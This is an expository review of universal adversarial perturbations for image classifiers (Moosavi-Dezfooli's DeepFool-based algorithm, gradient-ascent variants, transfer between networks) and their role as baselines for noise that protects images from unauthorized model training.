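# Universal adversarial perturbations as a baseline for protecting data from training

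## Fooling a trained model and spoiling its training data

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one small, fixed pattern that makes a trained model err on most inputs it is added to. For an image classifier, the pattern is a faint texture that a person can hardly see. Adding it to photographs of dogs, buses and teapots makes the classifier mislabel most of them. Researchers first studied UAPs as a weakness of trained models. Since 2021 they have also used them as a baseline in work on stopping people from training models on data they have no permission to use.

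Data-protection noise consists of small changes that an owner makes to data before release so that models trained on it perform poorly on ordinary, unaltered data. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name *unlearnable examples* for altered examples from which a model learns little or nothing usable. The paper's typical user is someone posting a selfie. The picture still has to look right as a profile photo, and the owner has only one chance to protect it, because after the upload they can neither revise the noise nor interfere with anyone's training run.

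Several groups have reasons to want this protection. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective noise for images, points out that lawsuits and regulation respond to misuse after it has happened, while owners lose technical control of their images once they release them. Its examples include two lawsuits filed in 2023 against Stability AI, a maker of image generators, one of them by the picture agency Getty Images. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also cites privacy law and the owners of proprietary datasets, who want leaked copies to be useless for training. Social media companies might also want it, since they could alter the user photos they publish and keep the clean originals for themselves. Most of the research concerns images, but *TextCloak* (2026) applies the idea to text that someone might use to fine-tune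 a large language model.

### Loss, gradient and a single altered input

A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that takes an input x (for a photograph, its pixel values) and returns a label. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the classifier is on x when the correct label is y. It is near zero when the classifier gives y a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which is the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and moves θ slightly in the opposite direction. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

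An attacker can use the same calculus with θ held still. The gradient with respect to x gives, for every pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack on this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. The result is an adversarial perturbation made for one input.

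Goodfellow and his co-authors use a linear model to explain why such tiny changes matter. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the step above shifts its output by ε·m·n. Larger images have more inputs, so the shift grows even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Changes with random signs mostly cancel. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and weights of equal size, the step shifts the output about 55 times (√n) as far as random changes of the same size typically do. This is a fair first explanation of why trained models tolerate random noise but fail on computed noise of the same size.

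Stronger attacks take many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the reference attack for the field:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π brings the perturbation back within its cap whenever a step takes it outside.

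### Norms and caps

The cap is the largest magnitude a perturbation may have, as measured by a norm. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest absolute change to any single value. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Projection clips each value separately under an L∞ cap and shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor under an L2 cap.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to the range 0 to 1. An L∞ cap of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by at most eight steps, about 3% of its range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Huang and other researchers in this area treat noise within that cap as imperceptible, and the cap is the usual choice for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes.

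An L2 cap limits the total size of the noise instead, so the noise can be concentrated in a few pixels. A common L2 cap on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of just over 2/255 per value if the noise is spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values. Noise that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an L2 length of about 1.7, so results under the two caps are not interchangeable.

With a norm in hand the definition of a UAP becomes exact. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, state it as a single v, with norm at most ε, such that the classifier's output on x + v differs from its output on x for most x. The share of inputs on which it differs is the fooling rate. (The comparison is with the model's own earlier prediction, so even an input that the model already had wrong can count as fooled.)

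### Two moments of attack

All of this requires a model that has already been trained. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates *evasion*, in which an attacker alters the inputs of a deployed model, from *poisoning*, which happens during training. It calls poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance an availability attack, and an attack in which the attacker can change the examples but not their labels a clean-label attack. Data-protection noise fits both descriptions. It differs from sabotage only in its purpose, and Li and colleagues concede that a firm could use it against competitors.

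The two moments pose different mathematical problems. To fool a finished model with parameters θ*, one looks for

max over v of the average of L(θ*, x + v, y).

To spoil training, as Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, formulate it, one looks for

max over δ of the average of L(θ(δ), x, y), where θ(δ) minimizes the training loss on the altered examples xᵢ + δᵢ.

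Fooling a trained model means adding noise to the test input while the model's parameters stay fixed. When the noise is added to the training data instead, the test input is clean, and the noise affects predictions only by changing the parameters the model learns. Optimizing this training noise directly would require differentiating through an entire training run for each update of the noise, which is infeasible for neural networks, so existing methods solve an easier problem instead.

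One substitute is to solve the first problem, fooling a trained model, and hope that the same noise spoils training. The owner takes a surrogate for the unknown model that somebody will train later, computes *error-maximizing noise* that raises the surrogate's loss, and releases the data with that noise added. *Error-minimizing noise* instead lowers the loss on the training examples towards zero, so that little seems left to learn. To compute it, the owner replaces the plus sign in the PGD step with a minus sign. Huang's team also updates the surrogate along with the noise. Both methods are evaluated by clean test accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered test data of a model trained on the protected data, and lower accuracy means stronger protection.

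The first results suggested that noise designed to fool a trained model does not spoil training data. Huang and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image its own error-maximizing noise, computed with 20 PGD steps, and networks still learned from the images. Later the same year, Fowl and colleagues reported the opposite. With 250 steps and the same cap of 8/255, clean test accuracy fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% of random guessing. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) accordingly lists strong adversarial attacks as the most successful approach up to then. The number of steps probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Fowl and colleagues reduced accuracy to 16.53% with only 50.

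Still, adversarial noise does not always spoil training. The table adds results from *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021), which used the same dataset, cap and network type (ResNet-18, a common image classifier) and measured 94.62% after training on clean data.

| Noise on the training images | Intended effect on a finished model | Clean test accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
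| Random noise | none | 90.52% | Fowl and colleagues |
| FGSM, one step | raise the loss | 76.35% | Fowl and colleagues |
| PGD, 250 steps | raise the loss | 6.25% | Fowl and colleagues |
| One loss-lowering pattern per image | lower the loss | 61.35% | Tao and colleagues |
| One loss-lowering pattern per class | lower the loss | 13.58% | Tao and colleagues |
| One random pattern per class | none | 10.12% | Tao and colleagues |

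FGSM fools finished models, but a network trained on FGSM images keeps most of its accuracy, possibly because FGSM is a weaker attack. Attack strength less easily explains a result on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Fowl and colleagues ran two versions of PGD there under the same 8/255 cap. Training with untargeted noise, which pushed each image towards any wrong class, gave 36.63% accuracy, compared with 66.56% for clean training. Noise that pushed all images of one class towards the same wrong class reduced accuracy to 1.45%. The researchers hypothesise that untargeted noise drives images into a small number of wrong classes, so its features do little to distinguish the training labels and the network ignores them.

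The researchers propose that the noise works by mislabelling. Noise that makes a trained network classify a photo of a dog as a cat contains real cat features, but the photo is still labelled "dog". A new network trained on such photos learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", so it classifies clean photos of cats as dogs. Replacing the original labels with the surrogate's wrong ones raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 6.25% to 75.69%, which strongly supports this explanation. On this account, spoiling depends on how the noise lines up with the labels, which a fooling rate does not measure.

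The bottom rows of the table show that noise can spoil training data without fooling a trained model. Random noise hardly disturbs a trained model, and loss-lowering noise helps it. But if every image of a class carries the same pattern of either kind, a network in training can use the pattern as a shortcut, predicting the label without learning much about the photographs, and the pattern is missing from clean data. Tao and colleagues generated the random patterns in 0.1 minutes without using a model. In their separate test of several architectures under an L2 cap, however, the random patterns failed against DenseNet-121, so a shortcut that works on one network may not work on another.

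### Shared, class-wise and sample-wise noise

How many patterns there are, and who gets which, turns out to matter as much as how anyone computes them. For a training example xᵢ with label yᵢ there are three possibilities:

- shared noise, xᵢ + v, one pattern for all examples;
- class-wise noise, xᵢ + δ_y with y = yᵢ, one pattern for each class;
- sample-wise noise, xᵢ + δᵢ, one pattern for each example.

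For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 that makes one pattern, ten patterns or 50,000.

A UAP in the strict sense is noise shared by all images. It is the easiest form to apply, and the owner need not know the labels. But a pattern present on every training image doesn't help a network tell a dog from a cat, so it cannot serve as a shortcut the way a class-wise pattern does. If it harms training, it must do so another way. For instance, the network may adapt to inputs that all contain v and then meet test inputs without it. Class-wise noise is directly linked to the label but, as Huang and colleagues note, is easier to expose. Sample-wise noise has no such explicit link and must be computed separately for each example.

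The literature uses "universal" loosely. The patterns that Tao's group calls universal are class-wise, and Huang's group used a procedure for making UAPs to produce class-wise error-maximizing noise. Readers therefore have to check whether a "universal" baseline in a results table uses one pattern or one per class.

### What a baseline is for

A baseline is an existing method run under the same conditions as a new one. If a new kind of noise lowers clean test accuracy to 20%, a baseline helps show whether the noise is well designed or whether any noise of that size would have done the same. The comparison is most informative when the two methods differ in known ways, preferably only one, because a gap between their results then has an identifiable cause.

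Huang and colleagues limited random, error-maximizing and error-minimizing noise to the same size and applied each to the same number of training examples, so differences in the results can't be due to larger noise or more perturbed examples. The two loss-lowering rows in the table are close to an ideal comparison, because both kinds of noise lower the loss of the same kind of trained model. Accuracy falls from 61.35% with one pattern per image to 13.58% with one per class, and the obvious cause is the form of the noise.

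A UAP is harder to compare with sample-wise error-minimizing noise because the two differ in the direction of the loss, the number of patterns, and often whether the surrogate had finished training when the noise was computed. If the UAP protects less, any of these differences could be responsible. To isolate the direction of the loss, an experimenter would need to compare the UAP with a single shared pattern that lowers the loss, using the same surrogate and the same cap. To isolate the number of patterns, they would need to compare it with error-maximizing noise computed separately for each example.

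## The first universal perturbation for image classifiers

*Universal adversarial perturbations*, a 2016 preprint by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, introduced the UAP that later researchers used as a baseline. It was published in 2017 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. At the time, an attacker had to compute a new perturbation for every image to fool a classifier. The paper shows that one precomputed pattern can fool a classifier on most natural images. Its attacks target classifiers that are already trained, and it covers training on perturbed images only as an attempted defence.

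### Two conditions

Write k̂(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an image x. The paper splits the definition of a UAP into two conditions on a pattern v:

- ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ;
- k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, for an image x drawn from the distribution of natural images.

The number ξ is the maximum ℓp norm of the perturbation, for a chosen p, and 1 − δ is the target fooling rate. With ξ = 10 and δ = 0.2, for example, the perturbation must have a norm of at most 10 and change the label of at least 80% of images.

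Any v that satisfies both conditions is acceptable, even if a smaller or more damaging one exists. Most later work treats UAPs slightly differently, as a problem of maximizing the average loss. The conditions don't involve correct labels, so someone with a trained classifier could compute a UAP from unlabeled photographs.

### Building the pattern image by image

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and a set X of sample images, and then works through them:

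1. Take the next image xᵢ and compare the classifier's labels for xᵢ and xᵢ + v. If they differ, v already fools the classifier on this image, so move on.
2. If they agree, find the smallest extra push Δvᵢ that carries xᵢ + v across the decision boundary, the surface that separates the region of one label from the region of another.
3. Add Δvᵢ to v.
4. Project v back within the cap.
5. After a full pass through X, measure the fooling rate on X. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ, and otherwise make another pass.

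Most of the work is in finding the smallest push. For that the algorithm calls a method that three of its four authors had published a year earlier, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. Take a classifier with two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign decides the label. Its boundary is flat, and the shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

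If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 5, then r = (−0.6, −0.8). This push has length 1 and brings the score to zero.

A neural network's decision boundary is not flat, so DeepFool approximates it. It replaces the network near the current point with a linear function, steps to the boundary of that function, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. To estimate the distance to the boundary of each rival class k, DeepFool divides the gap between the score of k and the score of the original label by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps toward the nearest boundary. Since the steps tend to end on the boundary, DeepFool finally lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

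DeepFool usually needs fewer than three of these steps. But it is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation. In the 2015 tests, it took about half a second per image for CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, on a modest graphics card. At that speed, one pass over 10,000 images could take up to 85 minutes.

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss for its full number of steps. A UAP built with DeepFool may therefore leave many images only just across a decision boundary.

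The projection returns the nearest vector within the cap. Suppose v has only three values, the cap is 10, and the latest push has brought v to (7, −12, 4). Under the L∞ norm, only the second value is too large, so the projection clips it to give (7, −10, 4), which changes the vector's direction. Under the L2 norm, the vector has length √(49 + 144 + 16) ≈ 14.46, so the projection multiplies every value by 10/14.46 ≈ 0.69, which keeps the direction and gives about (4.84, −8.30, 2.77).

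Either way, the projection undoes part of the push that DeepFool has just computed, and it can return earlier images to their original side of the boundary. This is one reason the algorithm makes several passes, and it is also why the algorithm may never finish. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), who built UAPs faster with ordinary gradient steps in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge.

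The pattern also depends on the order of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X five times for GoogLeNet and obtained five different patterns. The patterns look alike, but the normalized inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where identical patterns would score 1. A network has many UAPs, and the algorithm returns the first one it reaches.

### Fooling rates on ImageNet

The main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, to compute a pattern for each of six networks. The researchers then added each pattern to the 50,000 validation images, which had not been used in the computation. They capped the pattern's L∞ norm at 10, on a colour scale of 0 to 255, and its L2 norm at 2,000. An average validation image has an L∞ norm of about 250 and an L2 norm of about 50,000, so both caps are roughly 4% of the image's norm.

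Under the L∞ cap, the fooling rate on validation images was 93.7% for VGG-F, 93.3% for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, 78.9% for GoogLeNet, 78.3% for VGG-16 and 77.8% for VGG-19. Under the L2 cap, the rates ranged from 82.0% to 90.3%, and VGG-16, second from last under L∞, was the easiest network to fool. Calling one of these networks more vulnerable to UAPs than another therefore means little without naming the norm.

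The fooling rate on validation images was never more than 2.4 percentage points below the rate on the images used to build the pattern. Smaller samples worked less well, but a pattern computed for GoogLeNet from 500 images still fooled it on over 30% of the validation set, even though 500 images cannot cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, found that patterns computed from Microsoft COCO, a photograph collection the classifiers were not trained on, did about as well as patterns computed from ImageNet. Their comparison covered newer methods of computing UAPs and kept the cap of 10.

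These percentages measure how many images changed label, not how much accuracy fell. The DeepFool paper reports that CaffeNet mislabels 42.6% of clean validation images, so a good part of the 93.3% must be images that went from one wrong label to another.

The wrong labels were spread unevenly. For GoogLeNet, the researchers drew a graph with an arrow from class i to class j wherever the pattern moved most images of class i to label j. The graph had separate pieces, and in each piece most arrows led to a single label. The poster that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) presented at the conference shows part of the graph, with labels such as wardrobe, microwave, pillow and window shade. The algorithm does not specify target labels. The researchers guess that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them the easiest labels to move an image to.

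Dominant labels may matter for data protection, because Fowl and colleagues attributed the weakness of their untargeted noise on ImageNet to a similar concentration in a few wrong classes.

### The cost of using one pattern for every image

A perturbation that has to work on every image must be larger than one computed for a single image. DeepFool's single-image perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image's L2 norm on CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet, while the UAP cap was about 4%, or 15 to 21 times as large. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because the researchers chose the cap to keep the pattern hard to see and did not look for the smallest cap that would work. The gap is smaller in the L∞ norm. Shafahi and colleagues report that earlier UAPs on ImageNet used a cap of 10, while a cap of 2 is often enough to degrade a normally trained classifier badly when each image gets its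 own perturbation.

When a data protection experiment applies the same cap on perturbation size to every method, a cap that is generous for sample-wise noise may be tight for a UAP.

### Why one pattern can work on most images

It isn't obvious that universal perturbations should exist, because the smallest perturbation that moves an image across the decision boundary depends on the image. One that works for a photograph of a dog might do nothing to a photograph of a teapot. To explain why universal perturbations exist, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the shape of CaffeNet's decision boundary, using the L2 norm.

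"Universal adversarial perturbations" first compares the UAP with other patterns of the same length, including random vectors, a perturbation made for one randomly chosen image, the sum of many such perturbations, and the average ImageNet image. At a length of 2,000, the UAP fooled the classifier on 85% of validation images, and random vectors did so on 10%. On the poster, the best alternative reached 45%.

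According to theory, to fool a classifier on a given image, random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the distance from the image to the decision boundary, where d is the number of values in the image. The researchers estimate this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times the length of the UAP. If the boundary ran in unrelated directions near different images, the best universal pattern would need to be about as long as random noise. The UAP works at a tenth of that length, so the directions must be related.

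The researchers then measured how closely the directions of these pushes are related across images. The smallest push r(x) for an image meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They computed r(x) for many validation images, scaled each to length 1, and used them as the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values indicate how many independent directions the columns use. For a linear classifier with two classes there would be only one, because every push lies along the same line. For CaffeNet the singular values fell off much faster than for a matrix of random unit vectors, so most of the pushes lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

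If this subspace accounts for UAPs, even a random vector inside it should fool the classifier more often than a random vector from the whole space. The researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the 100 leading directions and tested it on images they had not used to find those directions. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of these images.

Confining a random vector to 100 well-chosen dimensions raises the fooling rate from 10% to 38%, which is strong evidence that the shared directions matter. The researchers attribute the larger remaining gap, from 38% to 85%, to the algorithm, which searches for a good direction, whereas their test used a random one.

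### Flat boundaries and curved ones

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), now joined by Stefano Soatto, gave a different account of the gap. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* works out what universal patterns should look like under two models of the decision boundary, one flat near each image and the other curved.

A flat boundary has an awkward consequence when there are only two classes. A pattern that pushes cats across the boundary into the dog region pushes dogs further into the dog region, so with balanced classes a single v can fool a linear classifier on at most half the images. The first theorem therefore asks for less, namely that either v or −v should change the label. Measure lengths in units of the distance from an image to the boundary, and suppose that the directions in which the boundary faces all lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then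 some v with length at most

√(e·m) / δ

satisfies the weaker condition on a share 1 − δ of images. (The letter e is the base of natural logarithms. The full theorem also allows the directions to lie slightly outside the subspace.)

This explains linear classifiers well, because with L classes m is only L − 1. For deep networks, the researchers found that m is typically larger than the number of classes, which makes the guarantee weak. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.2, the guaranteed pattern is about 260 times as long as the distance to the boundary, while the UAP for CaffeNet is only about 15 times as long as the average single-image push. The flat model allows for small universal patterns but doesn't come close to predicting how small they are.

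In the second model the boundary curves towards the image. Picture the image as a person standing a metre from a wall. If the wall is straight, walking parallel to it never reaches it, but if it bends round towards the person, walking sideways runs into it. A boundary that bends this way has positive curvature. Suppose that near almost every image the curvature is at least κ along most directions of some m-dimensional subspace. The second theorem then guarantees a true universal pattern, with no switching between v and −v, whose length is at most

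(1/κ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 1/√κ.

Quadrupling κ at least halves this bound. The fooling rate is at least 1 − δ − β, where β is the share of directions in the subspace that fail the curvature condition. The proof also shows that random vectors from the subspace should work as universal perturbations, which gives a way to generate them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the method on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They took 100 training images, found the boundary point nearest each one, and averaged the matrices of second derivatives at those points, which describe how the boundary curves. The leading eigenvectors of the average are the directions in which the boundary curves most strongly towards the images as a group. Random vectors from the span of these directions fooled nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length at which random noise fools most of them.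 The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to reach a similar rate. Random vectors from the subspace used in the flat model did clearly worse.

This is better evidence than the earlier 38%, because a random direction from the subspace works roughly as well as the algorithm's perturbation, leaving no gap to attribute to the search. The result also explains why UAPs are so varied, since any direction in the subspace works. The researchers think this is why fine-tuning a network on a handful of UAPs helped so little. But the quantitative test covers only one small network. For CaffeNet on ImageNet, the paper shows cross-sections of the decision boundary, which bends sharply along the UAP and looks nearly flat along random directions.

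More recent measurements complicate the curvature account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) derived a new formula for boundary curvature and argue that earlier estimates were inaccurate. They applied it to CIFAR-10 networks near 50 test images and found, in agreement with the 2017 analysis, that curvature and vulnerability are associated. In normally trained networks, however, the mean curvature near an image tended to be negative, so on average the boundary bent away from the image.

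Both findings can be true. The 2017 claim concerns a few directions that many images share, while Paiton and colleagues averaged over all directions, or over the directions in which the boundary lies closest to each image. They found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they examined. Settling the matter would require measuring the curvature along the shared directions with the new formula.

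*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) offers another explanation, based on what the network has learned to recognise. It follows a network's class scores as an image moves along a single direction, and reports that classes tend to be tied to particular directions. The network is easiest to attack along the same directions it uses to classify. On this view, a UAP pushes images along a direction tied to some class, which would explain the dominant labels more directly than curvature does. The UAP would also contain features that a new network might learn.

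### From one network to another

People protecting data need to know whether a pattern still works on a network other than the surrogate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested every pairing of their six networks under the L∞ cap of 10. Each row of the table gives the fooling rates, in per cent, of the pattern computed on one network.

| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
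|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 84.0 | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 45.5 | 78.9 |

Every pattern fools every other network on at least 39% of images, which is why the researchers call their patterns "doubly universal". The rates are highest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Between less similar networks, a pattern's fooling rate often drops by a third to a half.

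The patterns that fool their own network most often are not the ones that transfer best to other networks. The VGG-F pattern fools VGG-F on 93.7% of images but averages only 50% on the other five networks, while the VGG-16 pattern fools VGG-16 on 78.3% and averages 62% on the other five. A data owner who chose a surrogate network by how often its pattern fools that same network would therefore get a pattern that transfers less well.

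The 2017 analysis attributes transfer to curved directions shared by different networks. It found small angles between the leading directions of LeNet and those of a second CIFAR-10 network, and directions computed on CaffeNet mostly had positive curvature in VGG-16 too. Shared directions can't fully explain transfer, however, because the angle between two subspaces doesn't depend on their order, while transfer depends on which network the pattern was computed on. The VGG-16 pattern fools ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images, while the ResNet-152 pattern fools VGG-16 on 47.0%.

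Nearly a decade later, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites extensions of UAPs to object detection and image segmentation as proof that universality is a fundamental property of adversarial examples and not an artifact of particular architectures. That is a fair conclusion about the existence of UAPs, but how well a given pattern works depends heavily on the architecture.

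It also depends on details that the original paper doesn't record. Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to reproduce the results on five of the six networks with the same cap and 10,000 training images. Their patterns had the same fine line-shaped structures as the originals, but most were weaker. On its own network, the VGG-16 pattern had a fooling rate of 59%, compared with 78% in the original paper. The rate was 54% instead of 78% for VGG-19, and 73% instead of 84% for ResNet-152. Only GoogLeNet's was slightly higher, at 82%. Transfer to other networks fell more, with the GoogLeNet pattern fooling VGG-16 on 16% of images instead of 39%.

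Kühne and Tödtli blame differences in configuration. The original paper doesn't specify the network weights, so they used public ones. They also lacked the compute for DeepFool to check the boundaries of all 1,000 classes for each push, and checking more of them generally helped. The projection may also have contributed. Their pseudocode rescales the whole pattern at each update, while the original algorithm clips individual values under the L∞ norm. With a cap of 10, rescaling would turn (7, −12, 4) into about (5.83, −10, 3.33), shrinking the two values that were already within the cap. If their code does the same, their patterns would be weaker.

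The network most easily fooled by patterns from other networks differs between studies. In the reproduction, such patterns fooled GoogLeNet 55% to 60% of the time, more often than any other network outside the family they came from. Weng and colleagues, using newer methods, found that patterns transferred to GoogLeNet less well than to the other kinds of network they tested.

One remedy is to use more than one surrogate. Kühne and Tödtli computed a single pattern on GoogLeNet and VGG-16 together, switching networks with each image. It fooled GoogLeNet on 67% of images, VGG-16 on 61%, and ResNet-152, which was not used to compute it, on 41%. The pattern computed on VGG-16 alone had reached 60%, 59% and 38%, so the gain on the unseen network was three percentage points. A weighted average of two finished patterns did not help.

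When a results table lists "UAP" as a baseline, readers can't tell how effective the perturbation is from the name and the cap alone. On VGG-16, under the usual cap of 10, the DeepFool-based algorithm has a fooling rate of 78.3% in the original paper and 59% in the reproduction. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists a later method that reaches 97.4%.

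## Faster construction, and training on one shared perturbation

In a 2018 preprint, published in 2020 at the AI conference AAAI, Shafahi and colleagues replaced the image-by-image DeepFool search with ordinary gradient steps on batches of images. UAPs then took little enough computation to update at every step of a network's training, so they also trained networks on images that all carried a UAP. They wanted to harden the networks against attack, but the results are also relevant to whether a shared pattern spoils training data.

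### Gradient ascent on the average loss

The objective is the one given earlier for fooling a finished model: the highest average loss over a set of sample images, with v kept within the cap. Each step uses a mini-batch B, a small random group of those images, and in the PGD version the update is

v ← Π( v + α · sign( average over B of ∇ᵥ L(θ, xᵢ + v, yᵢ) ) ).

The only change from ordinary PGD is the averaging. Suppose B has four images, and their gradients for one pixel of v are +3, −1, −1 and +0.5. The average is +0.375, so the pixel gets brighter, even though this lowers the loss on two of the images.

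Projection follows every step. Without it the pattern would keep growing, since a larger pattern usually raises the loss further.

The average loss can be a misleading measure of how many images a pattern fools, because a single image can dominate it. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and it has no upper limit. Suppose one pattern fools nine out of ten images, with p = 0.1 and a loss of 2.3 on each, and leaves the tenth at a loss of 0.05. Another pattern fools only one image, with a loss of 30, and leaves the other nine at 0.05. The average losses are about 2.1 and 3.0, so maximizing the average loss would select the second pattern, even though it fools fewer images.

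Shafahi and his co-authors therefore clip each image's loss at a constant β, replacing L with min(L, β). With β = 9, the averages in the example become 2.1 and 0.9, and the better pattern has the higher one. Clipping also changes the direction of each step, because images whose loss exceeds β contribute no gradient. On Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, the attack worked better with β = 9 than without clipping.

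Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) independently arrived at the same remedy in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*. They explain that because the perturbation's size is limited, optimization tends to fit it to some images at the expense of others. Their limit on each image's loss is much lower, at −ln 0.2 or about 1.6, so pushing the correct label's probability below 0.2 does not improve the objective. A limit of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001.

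### How much faster, and how much stronger

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues attacked a wide residual network that scored 95.2% on clean test images, using 5,000 training images and a cap of 8. They compared four ways of turning the gradient into a step. Accuracy on test images carrying the pattern fell to 13.08% with momentum, 13.30% with ADAM (an optimizer that rescales each value's step) and 13.79% with PGD, but only to 42.56% with plain stochastic gradient descent. Plain descent probably did worse because it moves each value in proportion to the raw gradient, which can be tiny, and so made slow progress at the chosen step size. The other three patterns also had clearer geometric structure, including checkerboards.

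The researchers compared their gradient-ascent method with the older DeepFool-based algorithm on ImageNet, giving both the same 5,000 images, ten passes and a cap of 10 on the perturbation. The older algorithm reduced Inception-V1's accuracy on validation images from 69.7% to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds, while gradient ascent reduced it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. For VGG-16, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 36.0% in 6,076 seconds with the older algorithm and to 22.5% in 953 seconds with gradient ascent. More passes might have helped the older algorithm, but they would have made it even slower.

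*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that mini-batch ascent has since become the common way to build UAPs. It compares several methods using 10,000 ImageNet images and then 500. Its own method, DM-UAP, adds two inner loops to each step. The first adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss on the batch, and the second adjusts the images to lower it further, as error-minimizing noise does. The method then updates the pattern to raise the loss. A pattern that succeeds against these harder cases should depend less on the particular images and parameters used to compute it. The table also includes SGA, a 2023 method that adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. The figures are fooling rates in per cent under a cap of 10.

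| Method | VGG-16, 10,000 images | VGG-16, 500 images | ResNet-152, 10,000 images | ResNet-152, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool-based algorithm | 75.36 | 26.67 | 57.36 | 17.97 |
| Mini-batch ascent | 92.81 | 73.10 | 90.33 | 18.87 |
| SGA | 97.83 | 92.64 | 92.86 | 43.01 |
| DM-UAP | 98.43 | 96.78 | 92.90 | 83.92 |

The three newer methods perform similarly with 10,000 images but very differently with 500, where plain mini-batch ascent does hardly better than the 2016 algorithm on ResNet-152. This matters for a baseline because people protecting their own data may have only a few hundred examples. DM-UAP is stronger than mini-batch ascent but slower, taking 2 hours 21 minutes on VGG-16 compared with 28 minutes.

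Other recent methods use no images. *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) uses only the network's weights. Many image classifiers alternate linear layers, which can stretch a change in their input, with nonlinear layers that never enlarge it. A linear layer stretches some directions more than others. If a layer triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, a change of length 1 comes out with a length between 1 and 3, depending on its direction. Yan and Tian compute the direction each linear layer stretches most, then look for a pattern that, after passing through the earlier linear layers, lines up with that direction at every layer. Their pattern fooled VGG-16 on 93.40% of images but GoogLeNet on only 60.42%.

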